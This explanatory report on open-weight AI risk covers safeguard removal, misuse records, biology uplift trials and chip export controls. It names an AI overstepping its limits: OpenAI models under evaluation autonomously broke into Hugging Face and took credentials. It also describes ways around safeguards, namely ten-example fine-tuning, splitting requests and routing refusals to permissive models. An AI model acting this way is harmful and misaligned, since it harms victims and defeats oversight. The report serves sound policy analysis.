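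A larger model may also need stricter filtering. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the few harmful documents a filter misses could matter more. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need stricter filtering, and whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material that every filter would approve.

### Training a model to resist tampering

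A second line of research changes the finished model rather than the pretraining data. In "unlearning", the developer trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later harmful fine-tuning fail, for example by simulating such attacks during training and rewarding the model for withstanding them.

Developers often report that their defences against harmful fine-tuning withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. Developers usually test against a narrow set of attacks, and other researchers try different ones. Methods that do survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

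The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of protection. Several hundred is better than dozens, and thousands is better still, but Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training examples might be a greater obstacle than the computing, although nobody has established how great. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them burdensome.

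Researchers have suggested improving the defences by applying them for longer, starting them during pretraining, when filtering has worked best, or training against a wider range of attacks. Some kinds of knowledge may still be impossible to remove completely after pretraining.

Another proposal is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that someone who gets past its refusals receives instructions that don't work. So far, models trained this way have not reliably applied the false information to new questions, and teaching a model one falsehood can disturb other things it has learned.

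### Modular training

Filtering produces one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, but some customers, such as vaccine researchers, may legitimately need it. Modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio explored in 2026, aims to confine such knowledge to a separate part of the weights. A developer could then keep the sensitive part for vetted customers and release the rest.

If the separation is clean, the published model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover, which would make it more like a model trained on filtered data than one trained to refuse. But the general part of the model might still pick up some of the sensitive material during training, and users could teach it the missing knowledge from other sources. Tests of this method should therefore measure the same thing as tests of filtering: how much effort an outsider needs to restore the ability. They should also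 use a model large enough to have the ability without the safeguard.

### Filters that anyone can install

Open-weight models can also have external filters if the operator installs them. In August 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size.

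A filter of this kind leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so it does not reduce the model's underlying ability, though it may block some harmless requests. It can help a hospital that wants to keep staff from receiving dangerous advice, or a hosting company that wants to stop customers from misusing a model. Because the filter is small, running it alongside the main model takes little extra computing power.

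A filter released with an open-weight model works only while the operator keeps it on, so it does not stop someone who controls the computer and wants the harmful output. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release but trivial for users to disable.

### What remains unsolved

Filtering information about biological weapons out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using that information if it is supplied later. *Deep Ignorance* found that a model trained on filtered data could still answer questions on biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web, so they may find such documents without a user supplying them.

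Filtering may still help. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and if the same is true of models, a model without the background knowledge would make worse use of what it found. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Some unlearning methods did stop the models in *Deep Ignorance* from using dangerous documents, but tampering undid those defences. No known safeguard both prevents a model from using such documents and resists tampering.

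Protection is also hard to measure. There are many ways to change a model besides fine-tuning, and a defence that holds against one can fail against another. No set of tests yet covers them all, and most developers do not report such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running any before release.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by withholding part of the model. In split deployment, some of the weights run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the model can't work without the server and the developer keeps some control. Attackers can already reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and nobody knows how large it must be to stay secret. Constant communication between device and server also slows the model down.

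Two related ideas are further from practical use. One ties a model to specific secure chips, which many users don't have. The other encrypts the model so that it accepts only inputs the developer has processed, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. None of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

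## What attackers and defenders have done with each kind

Most recorded cases of misuse involve closed models, because the companies that host them can read the requests. Misuse of open-weight models on private computers seldom leaves evidence that outsiders can see. Defenders also use both kinds, and a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a closed model's safeguards can hinder their work.

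### Recorded misuse of closed models

Anthropic has published detailed reports on how people misuse Claude. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed and how much damage resulted or could have resulted.

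Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Claude helped 560 of them (67%) develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned.

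In September 2026, Anthropic described further cases that it had disrupted since December 2025. It chose them as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse:

| Case | Scale |
|---|---|
| Espionage by a group with apparent links to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| Espionage by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
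| A lone French-speaking activist attacking European political groups, spring 2026 | About 140,000 records stolen from one campaign platform |
| A network of more than 20 fraudulent dating apps, two weeks in April 2026 | More than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people contacted |

The dating apps advertised that all their members were human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. These personas sent roughly 2.4 million messages in the two weeks, and users paid to keep talking. The operators hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not make. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic (2025) had already reported a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that created false identities.

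In the September report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which involved distillation. All the other misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The stronger models' safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been on general release only since June, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Weaker models were evidently good enough for many of these operations. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matches Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so it could probably now do some of the same work.

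### Why misuse of open-weight models is harder to see

A host can publicly report the abuse it finds in its logs. When someone runs a model on their own computer, any logs stay there, so outsiders learn about misuse only through other evidence, such as a victim's complaint, a seized device or captured malware.

A surveillance system in Mali came to light because its builder used a closed model. According to Anthropic, one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to write most of the software for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce an AI-written dossier on any phone number. It runs entirely on local models, so when Anthropic banned the subscriber's account, the design work stopped but the system kept running.

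Misuse involving sexual images is easier to trace than most other misuse because the images circulate and have identifiable victims. Kapoor and colleagues found documented victims of open-weight image models as early as 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for intimate images, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but report little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Even when police or a child-protection group find an image, they may not be able to tell which model produced it.

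The record for closed models has gaps too:

- **Stolen access.** The French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers.
- **Divided tasks.** Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces.
- **Private channels.** Some business customers have agreements under which the host keeps none of their data.

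Stronger safeguards can also move misuse out of view. One unauthorised platform resold Claude to virologists in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Its developers built a system that sent requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. A fall in recorded misuse of Claude could therefore mean that people have stopped or that they have moved to other models.

These records can establish that a type of misuse happens and give a minimum for its scale, but they cannot show which kind of model people misuse more, because nobody knows the real detection rates. If hosts detected half of all misuse on their services and outsiders detected 1% of local misuse, a record of 100 hosted cases and two local ones would mean 200 actual cases of each.

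The records also rarely show how much harm AI added. A criminal who used Claude might have succeeded without it, and the logs contain no comparison group.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Recorded misuse is much rarer in biology. Anthropic's September report describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. All the users appeared to be working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Their research could have led to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons. In one case, safeguards limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design.

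Randomised trials can measure how much difference access to AI makes, which the logs cannot show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

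Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a stock list. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

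The AI group could use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial included no open-weight models.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

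The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, but the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among regular attenders. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and this difference was significant across all participants. Combining the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

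Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The result surprised many people because models had done well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement, which are hard to learn from text. Another is that novices did not know what to ask or could not recognise a wrong answer.

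A later analysis found that the models' own mistakes also mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They studied the DNA task, in which participants had to select the right pieces before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis recorded 56 of 60 participants as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four others used the wrong method.

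That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, although the 29 may have been more able than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at handling badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger effect.

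Other studies have found larger effects on planning and computer work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions or completed programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

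No published trial of this size has tested open-weight models or the strongest models of 2026. By late 2026, the best open-weight models had overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 on general benchmarks, so the Active Site result probably understates how much a downloaded model can now help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and designing new ones for experts. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether the trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside them.

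### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. It took several credentials and accessed a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the attack. Staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 logged events.

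The defenders first sent the logs to closed models through commercial APIs. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had said in a 30 June announcement, quoted by The Stack, that it had set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were "likely benign".

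Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The model helped staff work out what had happened, identify which credentials the intruder had accessed and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and didn't send any stolen credentials or attack data outside the company. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI later announced that two of its own models had carried out the intrusion while it was evaluating them.

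GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model. Forkast gives its size as 744 billion parameters, so storing its weights would take at least five 80-gigabyte accelerators, even at four bits per parameter. A reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for organisations with less hardware, but the incident does not show whether it would.

Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. This is a fair objection to a complete ban, although a capable enough open-weight model from another country might have worked.

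Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident shows that an open-weight model can be valuable to a skilled defender, but not how often defenders need one or how much the same model helps attackers.

### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

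Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that publishing models helps defenders. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. He said publishing models is the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". During an attack, a defender also needs a tool that won't refuse to examine malicious code and an account that the provider won't suspend.

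Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates his case and says developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. His main reason, according to The Next Web, is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Dario Amodei expressed a similar doubt in the July statement for Anthropic, rejecting the claim in an open letter signed by many technology companies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more, but he opposed a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both Delangue and Amodei have a commercial interest in this question, since Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed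 ones.

#### Cybersecurity

The argument that AI favors defenders is strongest in cybersecurity. A software company knows its own code and can search it for flaws before an attacker does. Once it fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. If AI makes flaws easy to find, companies could remove many of them permanently.

This depends on people installing the updates. Anthropic describes criminals who study newly published fixes and attack organisations that have not yet applied them, and AI speeds up that work too. In one intrusion, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group in the September report had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rewrite it until they could not.

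AI also helped Hugging Face respond quickly, but Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security staff and powerful computers. A hospital may have neither, and may need months to replace an old device after someone finds a flaw in it. Publishing a strong hacking model therefore probably helps well-resourced defenders a good deal but leaves slower organisations more exposed for some time. Whether defenders gain overall depends largely on how fast those organisations can update their systems.

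#### Biology

In biology, defenders have no equivalent of a software update that they can send to everyone within days. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei's example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

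A biological attacker also faces physical obstacles that have no close equivalent in hacking. In the Active Site trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given an equipped laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would have to obtain the materials first, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse an order.

These obstacles make an attack less likely but do not speed up defence, and a single successful attack could cause far more harm than most cyberattacks. The claim that wide access favours defenders is therefore much weaker in biology, even though open-weight models may help many researchers develop vaccines and treatments. Amodei's argument concerns models more capable than those in the trial, and only new tests can show how close current models come to that level.

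### Trusted access and preparation time

Trusted-access programmes are a form of partner access in which the developer relaxes some safeguards for vetted customers but can still monitor use and withdraw access. They are a middle course between offering a capability to everyone and withholding it.

Anthropic's most capable models block clearly malicious requests, such as requests to develop ransomware. According to Guru and colleagues, requests that could serve either attack or defence go through the company's Cyber Verification Program, so that verified defenders can continue their work.

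Anthropic considers trusted access the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its classifiers were designed to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let the two toxin projects in the September report proceed largely unhindered. A stricter filter would also have blocked medical research. The purpose of a request is often unclear from its text, so Anthropic wants to consider the customer's identity and institution as well, and to keep enough data to detect misuse.

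Such programmes have weaknesses:

- **Impostors.** Criminals already use false identities and stolen accounts. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, but the group did steal access keys from an AI supplier.
- **Exclusion.** The developer decides whom to trust. A small hospital or a researcher in an unsupported country may not qualify.
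- **Delay.** An organisation that applies only after an attack has begun may get access too late.
- **Confidentiality.** The customer must still send its data to the host, which Hugging Face avoided by running GLM-5.2 itself.

Trusted access is most useful while no open-weight model has the same capability. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by about five months in the latest UK hacking tests, which gives defenders time to prepare. Guru and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic studies its most capable model's hacking abilities before releasing it more widely, to design safeguards before attackers have access.

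Whether a five-month lead gives defenders enough time depends on their slowest step. Suppose a software company with early access needs one month to find a flaw and another to fix it, and its customers take up to six months to install the update. The last customers are protected after eight months, three months after an equally capable open-weight model appears. Customers who update within three months are protected in time. If a biological defence takes two years to develop, it arrives 19 months after the open-weight model.

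Defenders also have less time to prepare if attackers can misuse the closed model before an open-weight one catches up. Attackers might get past its safeguards, steal a customer's access or deceive the staff who verify users.

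## Compute as a point of control

How long defenders keep their lead depends partly on who can get the chips to train a rival model. Compute governance means using control over AI chips to influence who develops and runs AI. A government can count chips, license their sale and stop them at a border, but these measures don't work on a file of weights that anyone can copy. Compute governance is therefore strong at controlling who trains very large models and weak at controlling who runs a model that someone else has published.

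### Four properties of chips

The standard case for this approach comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors included researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They name four properties that make AI chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and large data centres can cover several football fields.
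- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another, whereas any number of people can use copies of a file at once.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- **Made by few suppliers.** One company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

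Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability and "medium" for excludability. The excludability rating seems fair for a closed model but too high for one with published weights. As a historical comparison, they cite the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

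Detection has limits even for the biggest sites. A satellite image may show a data centre but not which programs run inside it. To learn that, a regulator needs reports from the owner, which raise privacy concerns. A developer might also hide a site underground or spread one training run over many smaller sites, if that becomes practical.

### Training a model compared with running one

The four properties hold for some uses of chips and not for others:

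| Property | Training a very large model | Running a large open-weight model | Running a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes: tens of thousands of chips and a large power supply | Barely: one or two servers among thousands | No: a laptop looks like any other laptop |
| Excludable | Yes: chip sellers and cloud companies can refuse | Partly: one cloud company can refuse, but there are many others | No: the user already owns the machine |
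| Quantifiable | Yes: chips multiplied by time gives a maximum | Yes, but the amount does not reveal the purpose | Only by the owner |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes for new chips, but many companies rent them out | No: ordinary computers are everywhere |

Control through compute weakens quickly after training. Kimi K3, for example, can run on one server with eight B300 chips. A server with eight H100s, an older chip, draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly 1/2,500 of the power of the 20,000-chip cluster. A cloud company renting out such a server normally can't tell whether a customer is running Kimi K3, forecasting the weather or rendering film effects.

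None of the four properties holds when Gemma 4 12B runs on a laptop. Stopping that use would require controls on ordinary computers, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any such controls.

They acknowledge that regulating the running of models directly is hard, because individual copies need so little compute that finding the computers they run on is extremely difficult. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run them just as discreetly. They conclude that governments must also regulate development, which requires huge numbers of chips. For an open-weight model, training is therefore the last stage at which chips offer much control. If the developer is abroad, a government may have no influence over training except through the supply of chips.

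### How a training-compute threshold works

A training-compute threshold is a number of calculations above which a developer has extra legal duties. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six combines about two operations per parameter to process each token (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, which are those used for each token.

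For a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, which brings the strictest duties for such models. The developer can contest the presumption. In this example, about 11% more training data would put the model over the threshold.

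The fewer active parameters a model has, the more tokens it can train on before reaching the threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 16 trillion tokens, while a 12-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters would need about 139 trillion. European Commission guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The 12-billion-parameter model would pass that after only 1.4 trillion tokens.

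The compute estimate also shows why large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a data-centre chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days, while an eight-chip server would take 89 years. With chips three times as fast, the server would still take about 30 years.

The US set a higher threshold in its January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule, which the government stopped enforcing that May. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The EU's presumption applies at 10²⁵ operations whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

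### Objections to thresholds and the replies

Thresholds measure what went into a model, and critics object that this is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do.

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

For a distilled model, the formula counts the compute used to train the student but not the compute used to train the teacher, although the student benefits from it.

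**Compute at the time of use.** A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so one of UK AISI's 100-million-token hacking runs would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with Kimi K3. An attacker could make about 480,000 such runs before using as much compute as the EU's training-compute threshold, and none of that compute would count as training.

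Gomes adds that the most dangerous modifications need hardly any compute. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The Commission's guidelines impose new duties only on those who modify a model significantly, and removing its refusals would fall far below that threshold.

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it serves as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips. The threshold also spares thousands of small developers from duties meant for a few large ones. Capability tests can catch dangerous models that fall below it, and the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities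 are equivalent.

The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe supports this reply, because the developers with the largest budgets tend to reach new abilities first. A threshold is therefore likely to cover the first model with a new dangerous ability, but much less likely to cover the tenth, which may be smaller, cheaper and downloadable. Changing the threshold does not remove this weakness. Raising it keeps scrutiny on the frontier but exempts models with older, still dangerous capabilities, and lowering it to follow efficiency gains would eventually cover university projects and hobbyists.

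### US chip export controls in late 2026

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It later tightened the rules, then loosened and retightened them in 2026.

The loosening came in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now decides case by case. It set two numerical limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth, and the H200 falls below both. The exporter must also show that:

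- US customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the US has checked the chips' specifications;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

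Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason. By then Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, enough for thirty clusters of 20,000 chips. In late 2026, therefore, the Chinese government was itself blocking a large part of the supply.

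The US also tightened the rules on chips outside China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the rule still applied, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company could still rent the chips from a foreign data centre it did not own.

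An emergency rule of 16 November addresses that gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must now investigate whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the licences.

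Congress may go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a newer generation than the H200. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips are. The Match Act targets chipmaking equipment.

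### Smuggling and Chinese-made chips

Prosecuted cases give a minimum for smuggling. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. The US Justice Department broke up the network in 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or roughly a quarter of a 20,000-chip training cluster. The same chips could hold nearly 300 copies of Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter, so smuggling that matters little for training a frontier model can still supply more than enough chips to run one.

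In a larger case, US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped divert chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The $12 billion is not an estimate of smuggling, and nobody can infer the total amount smuggled from the cases that investigators happen to find.

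The evidence on Chinese-made chips is less direct. China is building its own AI chip industry, but without ASML's most advanced machines. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without these machines, but significantly less efficiently. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s suggests that it will accept a shortage now to create a market for domestic suppliers. Those suppliers do not seem to meet demand yet. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, which they would have had little reason to do if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful.

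### What Chinese open-weight models show about the controls

Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so these models are the main public evidence on whether the export controls work. Some people conclude from them that the controls are working, and others that they are not.

If the controls were meant to keep Chinese developers far from the frontier, they failed. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025 and approached the leading closed models despite severe restrictions on the company's hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that major open-weight releases narrowed the gap further over the following year. By December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about five months behind the frontier in UK AISI's hacking tests.

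On the other reading, the controls explain why a lag remains. Chinese developers have capable engineers and money, so a shortage of chips is a natural explanation for why they have not caught up. When Dario Amodei argues that distillation partly defeats the controls, he assumes that the chip shortage would otherwise hold these developers back more. The gap in scores has sometimes grown even as the lag in months has shrunk, which is also consistent with one side being able to use far more compute.

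Two facts weaken this second reading. Raschka found Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, much further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can pay for, so open-weight models can lag without a chip shortage. Chinese models also do not clearly lag by more than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024.

But the view that the controls failed also has a serious weakness, because China was never cut off from advanced chips. Its companies kept the chips they had bought before each rule, rented others abroad, bought licensed H200s and in some cases received smuggled ones. Near-parity under such porous controls is weak evidence about what strict ones would do. The evidence indicates only that the controls, as the US enforced them, did not stop Chinese developers from coming within months of the frontier. Nobody knows how much closer they would have come without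 the controls.

If renting chips abroad was important, models that begin training after the November rule takes effect should fall further behind. But Anthropic introduced its measures against distillation only a month before the rule, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the rule or those measures caused it.

Even strict export controls on chips would do little about misuse of a model once a Chinese company has published it. The controls limit the chips available in China, but a criminal in Europe can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on rented American hardware. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls can delay the next model or limit how many copies run inside China,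 but they cannot withdraw a model that has already been published.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Most people who need a large number of AI chips rent them, so cloud companies are well placed to check who these customers are. Banks already make similar checks under "know your customer" rules, which require them to verify identities and look for suspicious activity.

US export rules now include such checks. To get an H200 licence under the January rule, an exporter must list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. The November rule's ownership checks serve the same purpose in other countries. Sastry and colleagues discuss a broader scheme, in which cloud companies and developers would report large amounts of training compute to a regulator.

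A cloud company can identify customers who may be training large models without reading their data. It can multiply the number of chips a customer rented by the rental time and the chips' speed to calculate the largest training run the customer could have done on them. A customer who rents 20,000 chips for two weeks stands out. A customer could avoid notice by dividing the work among several cloud companies or hiding behind shell companies, so the regulator needs to combine reports from different providers, and the checks need to cover who owns the customer.

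The same checks are far less useful against someone who rents one server to run Kimi K3. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent that much, so lowering the reporting threshold to cover rentals that small would generate a very large number of reports and intrude on many lawful users. Even a correct report would contain only the customer's name and the hours rented, not what they asked the model to do, so it could help police after a crime but would seldom prevent one.

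Verifying people quickly is also difficult. In June 2026, when a US order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, the company could not check every user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone.

### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would build the check into the chip itself, and the simplest of these would verify the chip's location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, as drafted, would allow verification through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip.

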